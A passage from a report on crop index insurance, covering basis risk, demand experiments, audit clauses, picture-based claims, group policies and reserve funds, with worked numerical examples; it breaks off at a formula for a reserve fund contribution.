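Satellites also wear out, and their replacements do not record exactly the same values. Kenduiywo and colleagues found that one type of regression delivered about eight percentage points less of the possible benefit with greenness data from the American NOAA satellites than with data from NASA's MODIS instrument. They had fitted the regression separately to each source, so switching sources without refitting could reduce the benefit by more. Before switching to a new satellite, the developer should calculate payments from both the old and new satellites'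 data for as long as both are working, and compare the results.

### When the climate leaves the training data behind

Mazviona and Sølvsten (2025) argue in *Can index insurance keep up with climate change?* that a warming climate makes old records less reliable in two ways. Extreme weather becomes more common, so premiums based on the past are too low. The relationship between weather and yields also changes as seasons shift and crops reach new damage thresholds, which makes the index less accurate.

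They suggest that recent years may be more informative than distant ones, and recommend adjusting old data with climate projections and testing contracts against severe scenarios. But dropping old years also removes some of the few disasters in the data. Designers of drought insurance for Australian wheat used 31 years of data, which would contain only about three one-in-ten-year droughts. Even if a model caught all three, its long-run miss rate for such droughts could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. It may be better to keep the old disasters in the test and report the model's performance in recent years separately.

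A simple seasonal check is to compare the current weather with the range in the training data. Some models, such as random forests, average past yields, so they can't estimate a harvest worse than the worst one they trained on. Gupta and colleagues improved several simpler models of the 2012 drought by reweighting the training examples and selecting the most useful weather measures. The same changes did little for the neural network, which was still the most accurate. If the weather falls outside the training range, the scheme should send out extra field staff before it refuses any claims.

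### When claimants adapt to the model

Unlike rainfall, the photographs people submit and the records they keep are things they can change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) studied this behaviour with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones and predicted characteristics such as income, much as digital lenders do.

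The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, which showed how easy each one was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complex measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. The researchers then used these results to train a model that relied less on habits that were easy to fake.

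In the final stage, researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants also learned how the app made its decision. This disclosure reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, but reduced that of the model designed to resist manipulation by only about 8%.

The percentages may not carry over to insurance, because the experiment predicted personal characteristics instead of losses and an insurance payment could be worth far more than the reward. But a developer could use the same method before launch, paying volunteers to make a healthy field look ruined and measuring how often they succeed. Keeping the model secret is a weaker defence, because claimants can learn from each other what gets paid. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that regularly retraining a standard model in response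 to manipulation could work slowly or never stabilise.

### Who should certify the model

Farmers can't judge the quality of an index from the policy and its price, and insurers have little reason to improve quality that customers can't see. Carter, de Janvry and colleagues (2014), in *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries*, therefore call for public standards that limit basis risk. Carter and Chiu compare such standards to seed certification, in which agriculture ministries test how well seeds germinate. They also mention private certifiers such as UL, which tests product safety. Morsink and colleagues suggest their own measures as an industry standard that regulators could adopt, and cite the Philippines, where the insurance regulator already has performance standards for microinsurance.

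The certifier should be independent of the developer, the insurer and any government department that would have to pay more if claims rose. India's mentor agencies have the technical skill, but under YES-TECH they both advise on the models and approve the results, so they partly judge their own work. A university or national statistics office could do the job if it had its own budget and kept test data that the developer had never seen. If developers could choose and pay their own certifier, they would have an incentive to pick a lenient one.

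A certificate should apply to one version of a model, for named crops and areas, and expire when the developer changes the model or the satellite it uses. Carter warns that index insurance may never work where neighbours' losses differ too much, so a certifier must be able to reject an area however good the model is.

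## Learning from who buys and who renews

Farmers also judge insurance when they buy it, refuse it or don't renew it, and sales records cost much less than a certifier. For two decades, economists have run field trials, many in India, that change one feature of an insurance offer and count the sales. Demand falls when an index is more likely to miss a loss, but also when cash is short at planting time or farmers distrust the seller, so poor sales alone do not prove that an index is bad.

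### Price, cash and trust

*Barriers to Household Risk Management* (Cole, Giné and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of rainfall insurance in two Indian states. In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers sent insurance educators to 700 of 1,047 landowning households in 37 villages. In Gujarat, the women's organisation SEWA marketed the cover in 50 villages with randomly assigned videos and flyers, and offered random discounts in 20 of them. About a quarter of the households these efforts reached bought a policy. Almost nobody else in the same villages did, so the take-up rate depends heavily on which households the researchers count.

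The cover was expensive, with expected payouts averaging 46% of premiums (a pricing multiple of about 2.2). A 10% price cut raised take-up by 10–12%. At that rate, lowering the multiple to that of American home and car insurers would raise demand by 36–66%, but most households would still be uninsured. Some households received discounts so large that the expected payout was about 1.7 times the price, yet fewer than half of them bought the cover. Under Clarke's theory, extremely cautious people could refuse even at that price, but most villagers were probably not that cautious.

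Lack of cash may have been one obstacle. In Andhra Pradesh, the educator paid each household either Rs 25 or Rs 100 for its time, and Rs 100 was roughly the price of one policy. The larger sum raised take-up by 140%, or about 40 percentage points according to J-PAL's summary of the trials, *Demand for Rainfall Insurance in India*. Gratitude may explain part of the increase, because the same person paid the household and offered it the insurance.

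Trust also affected demand. In some visits, a local agent of BASIX, the microfinance company that sold the policies, introduced and vouched for the educator. Demand was 36% higher after these endorsements, although J-PAL reports no effect among households that did not already know BASIX. The trial may understate the effect of endorsements, because a quarter of the agents failed to appear or left too soon.

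The evidence on understanding is weaker. The contracts set their triggers in millimetres, but only 23% of households could show how long a given number of millimetres was. Educators showed half of the visited households these lengths on a ruler, with a chart that related rainfall to soil moisture. This did not change sales significantly, but the lesson added only about two minutes to the visit, so a better one might have worked.

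Most buyers took only one policy. Cole and colleagues argue that people with enough cash and trust would have bought several. But in Clarke's maize calibration, a fully informed buyer charged a premium 1.5 times the expected payout would insure less than 1% of the maximum loss. The trials did not vary basis risk, so they cannot show whether people bought so little because of basis risk or because they lacked cash and trust.

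### Moving the weather station

Hill, Robles and Ceballos (2013), in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, varied the distance between villages and their weather stations. They sold simple rainfall policies in 72 villages in Madhya Pradesh and put up three new weather stations in randomly chosen places. Villages assigned to a new station were on average 5 km from it, while those that relied on an old one were on average 10 km away. The researchers also gave out random discounts and held a second two-hour training session in 37 of the villages.

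Only 6.8% of the sampled households bought cover in 2011, and 4.0% in 2012. The table shows how each change affected take-up, in percentage points.

| Change | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price 10% lower** | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| **Distance to the station halved** | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| **Second training session (held in 2011)** | +5.0 | +0.5 (not significant) |

Halving the distance therefore raised sales by nearly a fifth in 2011. This estimate includes households near the old stations, which may differ from more remote households in other ways. An estimate based only on the random assignment is larger for 2011 but too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and it is close to zero for 2012. The evidence on price is stronger than the evidence on distance.

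A follow-up survey helps explain why distance might matter. In villages where the insurer sold nothing, only 14% of farmers thought that rainfall at the station resembled rainfall on their own land. A closer station made farmers more likely to think so. Farmers near the new stations knew slightly less about the policy than others, so better understanding probably does not explain their purchases.

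Price mattered more where the index was better. A 10% discount raised take-up by about 1.6 percentage points within 5 km of the station, but by only 0.4 points beyond 12 km. This fits Clarke's model, in which nobody buys a sufficiently poor index at or above its fair price. A government that subsidises a poor index may therefore spend a lot for few extra customers.

Hill and colleagues estimate that raising take-up by 10 points costs roughly $5 per household with discounts and $20 with training. Two new stations would cost $13.34 per household, or about $4.50 a year if they lasted five years. But this comparison assumes that each station adds almost 5 points. By the estimate in the table, a station that halves the distance adds little more than 1 point, which would make discounts much cheaper than stations.

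Mobarak and Rosenzweig (2012), whom Hill and colleagues cite, also found that demand fell as the price and the distance to the station rose. Such results are harder to interpret when families already share losses with relatives and neighbours, because these families need insurance less and may refuse even a good index. *Strategic competition in informal risk sharing mechanism versus collective index insurance* (2025) finds in simulations that index insurance becomes popular when basis risk is very low but competes poorly with informal sharing when basis risk is high.

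Informal help can also make an index more useful. Neighbours can support one family that loses its crop, but they can't do much when a drought ruins everyone's crops. If insurance covers the drought and relatives help a family whose own loss the index misses, the miss does less harm. Researchers who judge an index by its sales should therefore also record how much help households can expect from others.

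Farmers can judge a rain-gauge index partly by how far away the gauge is. They have no similar way to judge a learned loss estimate, so before the first bad season they would have to rely on published test results or the seller's reputation.

### What farmers would pay for fewer missed losses

Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021), in *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, measured basis risk for individual households instead of using distance as a proxy. They sold rainfall insurance to maize farmers in southern Zambia over three seasons and had rain gauges on some of the farmers' plots. They used these records to estimate each household's chance of having a drought but receiving no payment. The insurer changed the triggers and reference stations between seasons, so the researchers could compare the same household's purchases under different levels of basis risk.

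When the chance of a missed loss fell by 5 percentage points, households bought 32–38% more units. Because they had started with very little cover, this raised the insured share of their expected loss by only 1.66–2.77 percentage points.

Theory predicts a much larger response. The policies sold at an actuarially fair price, where the pricing multiple is 1. If farmers care only about the average and variance of their income, the best share of the loss to cover is:

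α = (p × (1 − q) − r) / (q × (1 − q))

As in Clarke's model, p is the chance of a loss, q the chance of a payment and r the chance of a missed loss. If p and q are both 20%, reducing r from 10% to 5% raises the best level of cover from 38% to 69%. Whatever q is, a 5-point reduction in r should raise cover by at least 20 points. The farmers' response was roughly a tenth of that. They may not have noticed most of the improvement, or a lack of cash or trust may have kept them from acting on it.

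Kodama and colleagues conclude that reducing basis risk would probably cost more than it was worth. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes between seasons may have affected sales. Its conclusion also depends on how much extra cover farmers choose to buy, so it is a poor guide to compulsory schemes, where everybody already has cover. In the worked example from Clarke's model, reducing missed losses from 40% to 20% raises a fully insured person's certainty equivalent from 74.1 to 79.5. Every member of a compulsory scheme would receive that benefit without buying more cover.

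Farmers in Punjab, Pakistan, also said they would pay a little more for a better index. For *Demand for Crop Insurance*, Baylis, Naeem and Zappalà (2025) interviewed about 2,000 farm households in 101 villages in late 2024. They described three policies, each worth 30,000 rupees an acre, and asked what the farmers would pay for them. One policy paid after a severe fall in the district's average yield, another used the average yield of the tehsil (subdistrict), and the third used the yield of the farmer's own plot. Farmers offered about 10% less for the district policy than for the own-plot policy.

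That difference looks too small. Baylis and colleagues set the trigger at a yield 80% below the ten-year average, and a whole district is far less likely than a single field to lose that much. The answers were also hypothetical. The farmers practised by bidding real money for a chocolate bar, but nobody had to buy the insurance. The 10% figure is therefore better evidence that farmers dislike a coarse index than of how much a finer one is worth to them.

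Beliefs about the weather also affected the answers. Farmers in half of the villages learned how many rainy days their area had over ten years and how warm it had been. This information modestly raised what they would pay and closed about 23% of the gap between their offers and the payout they expected. Of the 2,043 wheat growers, 181 said they did not want the insurance even for free.

*Basis risk, social comparison, perceptions of fairness, and demand for insurance* (Kramer, Porter and Wassie, 2026) reports that, in an Ethiopian experiment, complete cover made insurance seem fairer and raised what farmers would pay. Telling farmers about their neighbours' payouts also made index insurance seem fairer. Both effects were strongest among men and people who knew little about insurance.

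### Why people renew

Farmers in Madhya Pradesh said they would be much less willing to buy insurance if it had paid nothing after a bad year. In the villages where Hill and colleagues sold no insurance, 76% of farmers said they would buy cover if the previous year had been good and the policy had paid nothing, compared with 27% if the previous year had been bad and the policy had still paid nothing. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that most buyers would renew after a good year without a payout, but not after a missed loss.

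Actual renewals are harder to interpret. In the same trial, households that received a payout in 2011 were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy in 2012. Buying in 2011 without receiving a payout had no clear effect on buying in 2012. But only 14 households received payouts, and they were not a random group.

Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2012), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, found similar behaviour in northern Ghana. They randomly gave farmers cash, free rainfall insurance, the chance to buy it, or a combination of these. Farmers' demand for insurance in later years rose strongly after they or people in their social network received a payout, and after poor rain in the village. Hill and colleagues found no effect from other villagers' payouts, but they had no data on which villagers knew each other.

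Karlan and colleagues suggest three reasons for this pattern. Farmers may be learning how well the index follows their losses, they may be learning whether the insurer keeps its promises, or they may give too much weight to recent events. Only the first concerns the quality of the index. A farmer who receives an unneeded payment in a good year may also renew, so many customers could renew even if the model paid out at random.

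An insurer could learn more by calling a random sample of customers after each season, including those who left, and asking whether they had a severe loss. It could then compare renewal rates for customers who had a loss but no payout and customers who had neither. If the first group leaves much more often, unpaid losses are driving customers away. If both groups leave equally often, the price or a lack of cash is a more likely reason.

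Even this comparison works only after a bad season. If severe losses come one year in five, the chance of five seasons passing without any is about one in three. Until a bad season comes, customers of an excellent index and of a useless one can have much the same experience.

Farmers can also misjudge an index after years of experience. In *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers’ Weather Index Insurance Products*, Ceballos (2017) simulated rainfall around a group of Uruguayan farms with insurance against excess rain. Depending on a farm's location, the policy would have failed to pay in one to five out of ten cases of critical rainfall on the plot. Farmers knew that this risk grew with distance from the gauge but overestimated how fast, so their demand would reflect an inaccurate picture of the product.

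### Experiments that can separate the reasons

When surveyed in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, people who had not bought insurance most often said they lacked the money. Surveys like this can't establish why people didn't buy, because a farmer who says the premium was unaffordable might have found the money for a better policy. Testing one possible reason requires an experiment that changes it while keeping the others the same.

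3ie's *Experimental games to teach farmers about weather index* (2020) describes a Kenyan trial that can separate the effect of a finer index from the effect of understanding the insurance. Researchers randomly offered farmers an index based on areas of either 5 by 5 km or 10 by 10 km. They also randomly chose which farmers would play a game that taught them how the insurance worked. If the finer index sells better only among farmers who played the game, poor understanding had kept the others from seeing its advantage. If it sells better among farmers whether or not they played the game, farmers can recognise a better index without much help.

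The same design would work for a loss estimate from a learned model. A developer could offer two versions of the model at the same price in randomly chosen villages and publish the share of severe losses that each version missed in tests. The developer could also let a third group pay the premium after harvest, to learn how much demand depends on cash at planting time. The trial would need enough villages to detect small differences, because with take-up around 5%, most households buy nothing under any version.

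Even a well-designed sales experiment measures what people choose, not how much the product helps them. *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (2017) compares people's insurance choices with the expected benefit of those choices and finds that take-up is not a reliable indicator of welfare. The changes that made people buy more were also different from the ones that made them better off. For example, sales of a harmful policy can rise because the seller is persuasive, and people can turn down a useful policy after an honest explanation of which losses it may fail to pay for.

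### Cover that people do not know they have

Zambia has had both voluntary and automatic insurance. In the 2016–17 season, a cotton company offered weather cover to its 46,346 contract farmers, and 3ie reports that 4,338 of them, about 9%, signed up. The government attached weather cover to its subsidy for seed and fertiliser. According to WFP, the UN's food aid agency, this scheme insured 1 million farmers in 2021, which gave Zambia more people with microinsurance than any other country. About 95,000 of the farmers received payouts, averaging roughly $14 each.

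Most of these farmers could not have judged the product. Columbia SIPA's *Building Farmer Resilience* (2026) cites a study by Blakeley and colleagues (2026), *Why Didn't I Get a Payout?*, as finding that about 75% of farmers did not know they were insured. The same presentation gives a figure of about 90% after the national rollout, without explaining the difference. With either figure, enrolment was not evidence that farmers wanted the cover.

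When a serious drought came in 2022, payouts were only about a third of premiums. Columbia SIPA says comparable products paid two to four times their premiums that year. The Zambian government then reconsidered how it had set up the insurance. In a voluntary market, many customers would probably have left after such a season, but people cannot leave in protest if they do not know they are insured.

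Farmers who have never heard of the policy also lose one of the main benefits of insurance, because they have no reason to change how they farm. In Ghana, insured farmers invested more and took more risks with their crops because they expected some help if the season failed.

Communication can be better in a smaller scheme. FSD Zambia (2026), an organisation that promotes financial services, reports that 94% of farmers in its own insurance project received information about the cover and 62% understood it well or very well. The evaluation sampled 500 people, including existing insurance clients, so these figures are probably higher than they would be among farmers in general.

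Bundling insurance with something else can hide a poor index in a similar way. *Building Farmer Resilience Through Responsible Insurance* (Aguilar Rocha, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking whether the package is better with the insurance than without it. One example it gives is a company in Bangladesh that combines livestock cover with vaccination. Vaccination reduces the number of deaths, which makes the cover cheaper, and the cover pays for animals that die anyway. Adding weak insurance to a fertiliser package, by contrast, can increase enrolment without helping anybody.

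When insurance is bundled with another product, such as a loan, missed losses can also harm that product. BASIX sold both loans and rainfall insurance in Andhra Pradesh but chose not to combine them. According to Cole and colleagues, its managers feared that borrowers would stop repaying their loans and claim that the insurance should have paid.

### Replacing the lost information

Refusing to buy can be a sign of a poor index only if people know about the cover, are free to decline it and would have to pay a meaningful share of the cost. In Pakistan's Punjab, almost nobody took up the government's crop insurance unless it was free, and India's national scheme also depends on large subsidies.

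A large subsidy can make insurance based on almost any index worth buying. In the worked example, full cover costs 14.4 a year, and the person's certainty equivalent without insurance is 76.9. The table shows what happens if a government pays four-fifths of the premium.

| Full cover | Certainty equivalent at full price | Certainty equivalent with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| **Index misses 40% of losses** | 74.1 | 88.4 |
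| **Index pays at random and misses 80% of losses** | 65.4 | 81.1 |

With the subsidy, a sensible person would buy insurance even if it were based on an index unrelated to losses, so high enrolment would be evidence only of the subsidy's size.

A subsidised scheme could recover some of this information by letting a random sample of members choose between the cover and its full cost in cash. In the worked example, a well-informed person would choose the cover if the index missed 20% of losses and the cash if it missed 40%. The scheme should pay the cash after harvest, so that members don't choose it just because they are short of money at planting. It should also tell members how often the index has missed severe losses, because otherwise they would mostly be judging the insurer's reputation.

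A compulsory scheme has to rely on direct measurement. It can start by asking a random sample of members whether they know they are covered, what would trigger a payment and whether they had a severe loss last season. With 400 independent answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. People in one village tend to give similar answers, so a survey that visits only a few villages needs more respondents to reach the same margin of error.

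A scheme can also compare past payout years with farmers' lists of bad years, as IRI did in Zambia. Aguilar Rocha and colleagues cite a plan for Nigeria in which 60 to 100 village focus groups would give a reliable result. In one Ethiopian case covering 1983 to 2020, only about half of the payout years matched the farmers' accounts. The index paid nothing in 1991, 1994, 2002 and 2009, which farmers ranked as severe, and it paid in 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2017, which they did not consider bad. Farmers may have misremembered some of the older years, so a scheme should check those mismatches against harvest records before concluding that the index was wrong.

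## Adding a second route to payment: audits, photographs and reserve funds

When an index misses a severe loss, the insurer or a charity sometimes pays anyway. Farmers can't plan around these voluntary payments because, as UC Davis points out, they don't know whether the provider will pay the next time the index fails. A second route to payment written into the contract is more dependable.

The best route depends on why people went unpaid. Measuring a village's harvest can correct design error, but paying a farmer whose losses differ from the village's requires evidence from that farm.

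### Two triggers for Malian cotton

Before launching cover for cotton farmers in southern Mali in 2011, researchers drafted a contract based on the average yield of about ten neighbouring village cooperatives. According to I4 (2014), a research initiative on index insurance, the cooperatives' leaders objected that one village could have a poor harvest while the average was close to normal. They wanted an index for each village, but an insurer would probably have refused, because the 20 to 30 closely connected members of a cooperative could easily collude.

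The researchers proposed a double-index contract that would pay farmers only if their village's yield fell below 750 kg per hectare and the ten-village average fell below 900 kg. The second condition makes it harder for one village to fake a bad season. I4 calculated that a contract based only on the ten-village average would miss 45% of low village yields, while a double-index contract with the same premium would miss 7%. The premium can stay the same because the insurer no longer pays villages that had good harvests in a bad area. AMA Innovation Lab's *Using Index Insurance to Promote Investment in West* (2017), from a research programme at the University of California, Davis, gives the contract a less favourable failure rate of 15%.

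This design reduces the part of individual deviation that comes from differences between villages, but a farmer who loses everything in a village with a normal harvest still receives nothing. It also protects less well against cheating in mediocre years. If everyone expects the ten-village average to be 850 kg per hectare, a village that harvested 800 kg can qualify by hiding a little over 50 kg.

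In the contract that went on sale, the village triggers ranged from 264 to 913 kg, because the designers adjusted them to keep the price the same everywhere. Some villages therefore qualified for a payout only if their harvest failed almost completely. Only 16 of 58 cooperatives bought the cover, although none paid more than the actuarially fair price and some paid half of it. A military coup in March 2012 cut the project short.

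### Letting farmers call for an audit

An audit clause saves money by measuring harvests only where someone has reason to think the index is wrong. An Ethiopian project added one to its rainfall cover in 2012 and called it gap insurance. If the index paid nothing after a widespread crop failure, policyholders could petition for a crop-cutting experiment. AMA Innovation Lab's *Addressing the Challenges of Basis Risk in Index Insurance Using Gap Insurance* reports that farmers at one site did so for wheat and haricot beans. Field staff completed both sets of crop cuts on time, and neither yield was low enough to trigger a payment.

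Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, calculated when audits are worth their cost. They asked 323 rice farmers in north-eastern Tanzania to recall their yields over ten years, and fitted a satellite model to the averages of ten small zones. The model usually recognised bad seasons. It predicted a high yield in only three of the 25 cases where a zone lost more than 5% of its normal harvest. But it understated the worst losses. Four zones lost more than 25% in a season, and its loss estimates never exceeded 20%. Biology may partly explain this, because a rice plant short of water cuts back on grain first and keeps its leaves healthy.

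The contract pays the audited loss if it exceeds the satellite estimate by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it pays the satellite estimate. Suppose the margin is 15% of a normal harvest. A zone with a measured loss of 50% and an estimate of 20% would receive 50%. A zone with a loss of 30% and the same estimate would receive 20%, because the error is too small to justify an audit. With this margin, the contract fully compensated the two worst losses in the data.

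Without audits, errors in the satellite model removed 53% of the benefit that farmers would get from a perfect zone index. If each audit cost 2% of the sum insured (about a third of the fair premium), a margin of 10% reduced this loss to 37%. Flatnes and colleagues then simulated how many moderately cautious farmers would gain from each type of contract.

| Contract | Share of farmers who would gain |
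|---|---|
| **Crop cuts in every zone, every season** | 16% |
| **Satellite estimate only** | 27% |
| **Satellite estimate with audits** | 36% |

Measuring every harvest is the most accurate method, but it ranked last because of its cost. These results are optimistic because the model was tested on the same harvests it was fitted to. The simulation also assumes that farmers know their zone's average yield exactly and always request an audit when entitled to one.

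Boucher, Carter and colleagues (2021) tested satellite-based insurance for maize seed in Tanzania and Mozambique, as they report in *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture*. If more than 30% of the insured farmers in a zone of two or three villages complained, the insurer had to arrange crop cuts. The researchers expected the Tanzanian index to fail for severe losses 13% of the time, according to AMA Innovation Lab's *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*. Farmers could complain by text message, which was free in Mozambique, but the researchers felt they were reluctant to. In the second year, government extension officers, who advise farmers, checked the estimates. Audits led to several payouts, though Boucher and colleagues say the process still needs work.

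A 30% threshold can be hard to reach even after a disaster. If 80% of farmers lose their crops and a third of them complain, only 27% of all farmers have complained, so no audit takes place.

### What it costs to find a missed loss

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 villages suffer severe losses. The model triggers payments in 140 of them and misses the other 60, a miss rate of 30%. It makes no unneeded payments, so 860 villages receive nothing. Field staff audit the 100 unpaid villages nearest the trigger and find 40 of the 60 missed losses, which reduces the miss rate to 10%.

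Suppose each audit costs $400 and each qualifying village receives $5,000, or $100 for each of its 50 insured households. The table compares this with other ways of choosing villages.

| Unpaid villages audited | Missed losses found | Miss rate afterwards | Audit cost | Extra compensation | Audit cost per dollar of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 nearest the trigger** | 40 | 10% | $40,000 | $200,000 | $0.20 |
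| **100 at random** | about 7 | 27% | $40,000 | $34,900 | $1.15 |
| **All 860** | 60 | 0% | $344,000 | $300,000 | $1.15 |

After the first 100 targeted audits, checking the other 760 villages would find 20 more losses at a cost of $3.04 per dollar of compensation. Whether that is too much depends on how badly people need the money. In the worked example from Clarke's model, where the index misses 20% of losses, a dollar paid after a missed loss is worth about $2.40 in premiums to the buyer. One dollar of that funds the payment, so the buyer would accept audit costs of up to about $1.40, ignoring the insurer's mark-up. By this measure, the first 100 audits are well worth their cost, but checking the remaining villages is not.

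The extra compensation costs much more than the targeted audits. It raises total claims by 29%, from $700,000 to $900,000. IRI estimates that yield audits in Zambia would raise claims by about 25% and increase the share of farmers' reported historical risks that the insurance covers from about 30% to 50–60%.

The example assumes that missed losses are concentrated near the trigger, which may not be true. *Expanding Insurance Coverage* (Puangjik, Kodidala and colleagues, 2024), a student project at Columbia University, examined Zambia's 2022 season, when a satellite index would have paid in 57 of 115 districts. By the project's yield measure, about 60% of the other 58 also deserved a payment. Its percentages imply the following results for audits in 14 or 28 of those 58 districts.

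| How the auditors choose districts | Deserved a payment, out of 14 | Deserved a payment, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearest the satellite trigger** | 9 | 17 |
| **Worst according to extension officers** | 5 | 16 |
| **At random (expected)** | about 8 | about 17 |

Neither method clearly beat a random choice, although the officers found more severe losses. Payments averaged 43–51% of the sum insured in the districts they chose, compared with 32–38% in districts near the trigger. One very bad season is weak evidence, because almost any choice will find losses when most unpaid districts have low yields. A scheme that already takes random ground samples each season could use them to check whether closeness to the trigger predicts missed losses.

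Some missed losses will be far from the trigger. For example, auditors will find a green soybean crop with empty pods only if somebody reports it.

Audits can also be wrong. IRI found that yields in Zambia often varied more within districts than between them, so a few unrepresentative crop cuts can make a normal harvest look poor. Because an audit can add a payment but not take one away, such errors raise the cost of the scheme. Taking more crop cuts per village would reduce these errors but make each audit more expensive.

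### Who may call, and who pays for a false call

Flatnes and colleagues suggest that the insurer should pay for an audit that proves the farmers right, and the farmers for one that doesn't. Ignoring caution, it makes sense to call for an audit if the chance of success is above:

fee / (fee + payment)

In the invented example, a village risks a $400 fee to gain $5,000, so it should call for an audit whenever its chance of success is above 7%. The fee would deter only villages that are very unlikely to succeed. A farmer who had to pay the fee alone would risk $400 to gain $100, and should call for an audit only if the chance of success is above 80%.

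Splitting the fee among 50 households reduces it to $8 each, but a family that has just lost its crop may not be able to risk even that. The insurer could add the fee to the next season's premium or allow each village one free audit every few years. A complaint threshold avoids fees but excludes people who have no phone or don't know they are insured. Most farmers in Zambia's national scheme did not know they were. UC Davis adds that farmers must be able to complain without fear of the consequences.

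Extension officers can call for an audit on behalf of people who would not complain themselves, but Puangjik and colleagues warn that officers may also exaggerate losses to bring money into their district. With an audit clause, the insurer pays only for a set of crop cuts when a report is false, which costs much less than a payout. Anyone requesting an audit has to do so before harvest, because field staff can't sample a crop that farmers have already cut.

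### Photographs of the field

Photographs can document individual losses that a village audit would hide in an average. They can also correct design error, because an assessor judges the field directly. In picture-based insurance, farmers photograph their crop with smartphones through the season, so the assessor can compare its condition before and after the damage.

*The feasibility of Picture-Based Insurance (PBI)* (Ceballos, Kramer and Robles, 2019) reports a test of insurance based on farmers' photographs in India's rice and wheat belt. Severe damage was visible in the pictures from 71% of affected sites, while index products detected it at no more than 34%. Nearly two-thirds of the trained farmers took at least four pictures. If the others took too few to support a claim, and the 71% applies only to farmers with enough pictures, photographs would document slightly less than half of all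 severe losses.

Insuring a single field brings back moral hazard, although the later wheat trial in Punjab and Haryana found no sign that insured farmers neglected their crops. The owner may also photograph only the worst corner. In Ethiopia, field staff take the pictures instead, including some before any damage occurs. According to Kramer and colleagues, agronomists then review the pictures and can recommend an ex gratia payment if the weather index has paid little or nothing. This makes cheating harder, but it takes staff time and leaves the payment to the agronomists' discretion.

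Automated reading could make photographs affordable for very small policies. In a Kenyan project described by IDRC, a Canadian research funder, a premium of 200 shillings buys cover of up to 2,000 shillings, about 21 Canadian dollars. An expert visit could easily cost more than the maximum payout. The project team has developed three machine-learning models that classify maize growth stage, damage type and damage extent from photographs.

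*See It Grow*, by Kramer, Cecchi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of picture-based insurance in about 190 Kenyan villages, and 3ie lists another trial in India as completed in February 2025. In 2026 India was preparing nationwide pilots that would bring picture-based estimates to a much larger scheme.

### When both checks miss the same loss

A photograph model adds little protection if it fails on the same fields as the satellite model. If the two models miss shares a and b of severe losses, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

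ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the satellite model misses 30% of losses and the photograph model misses 29%. If their misses are unrelated, about 9% of losses go undetected. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 19% do. If the satellite model misses every loss that the photograph model misses, 29% go undetected, so adding the photograph model reduces undetected losses by only one percentage point.

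Both models are likely to miss the same losses if they assess a crop by its leaves. A photograph would reveal empty soybean pods only if the farmer opened some in front of the camera. The models can also share errors if developers train both on the same falsified yield records, or train one to reproduce the other's estimates.

Before launch, the developer should therefore test the photograph model on fields where staff have measured a severe loss that the satellite model missed.

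India's national scheme already has a separate route for flooding and other damage to individual farms, but the time limit is strict. Rural Voice's *Fasal Bima* quotes an expert as saying that claims reported more than 72 hours after the event are automatically rejected. Down To Earth's *When crop insurance fails farmers* describes a Maharashtra farmer who lost his entire paddy crop to rain in October 2025. He filed a claim promptly but received Rs 2.30, and the stated reason was "insufficient loss" on satellite imagery. Individual claims offer little extra protection if the insurer checks them with the same kind of images it uses to estimate the area's yield.

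### Policies sold to a group

Neighbours often know without photographs who lost a crop. Under a group policy, the index sets the total payment and the members use this knowledge to divide it.

Suppose a village has 20 households that each normally harvest crops worth $100. Eight lose everything and twelve lose nothing, so the average loss is 40%. An accurate area index pays $40 per household, or $800 in total. With individual policies, every household would receive $40, including the twelve with good harvests. With a group policy, the village could give the whole $800 to the eight households that lost their crops and cover their losses completely. But if the index misses the village's loss, the group has no payout to divide. Group policies therefore reduce individual deviation but not design error.

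Researchers have tested this idea with iddirs, Ethiopian funeral societies whose members already help each other. *Offering rainfall insurance to informal insurance groups*, by Dercon, Hill and colleagues, reports a trial in which take-up was considerably higher when group leaders had learned about sharing basis risk. *Insuring against the Weather*, by Berhane, Clarke and colleagues (2013), found that selling insurance through iddirs with sharing rules set in advance also raised take-up, and that insurance strengthened existing sharing. Higher take-up does not prove that the money reached the members who had lost most.

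Moral hazard is easier to control in a group. If the index covers a large area, one member's neglected field barely changes the total payment, so any extra share for that member comes from neighbours, who can see what happened. Favouritism is a bigger danger, because leaders may give more to relatives or allies. Carter and colleagues recommend credible rules for dividing payouts. Strict rules limit favouritism but leave less room for the local knowledge that makes a group policy useful.

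Debts can make it harder for a group to divide a payout. Mali's cotton cooperatives are jointly responsible for their members' loans, and I4 reports that 79 of 240 cotton growers surveyed after a bad season had struggled to repay. Farmers repeatedly described tensions in their villages. Members of such a group may want to use a payout to clear shared debts before compensating the people with the largest losses.

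The Ethiopian gap insurance project used both remedies. Crop cuts could correct the index when it was wrong for an area, and savings and loans within the iddirs could help individual members.

### Reserve funds

Audits, photographs and neighbours can identify losses the index missed, but the scheme still needs money to compensate people for those losses. Boucher and colleagues included the expected cost of these payments in the premium. Another option is a reserve fund that pays when the index should have triggered a payout but didn't.

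Alqahtani, Chumacero Delgado and colleagues, in *Establishing a Complementary Risk Fund for Index Insurance*, a student project at Columbia University for the World Bank, estimated the size of such a fund for 166 Ethiopian villages. They compared what a satellite index would have paid from 1983 to 2020 with farmers' rankings of their eight worst years. The annual contribution per village is:

E + r × (V − E)

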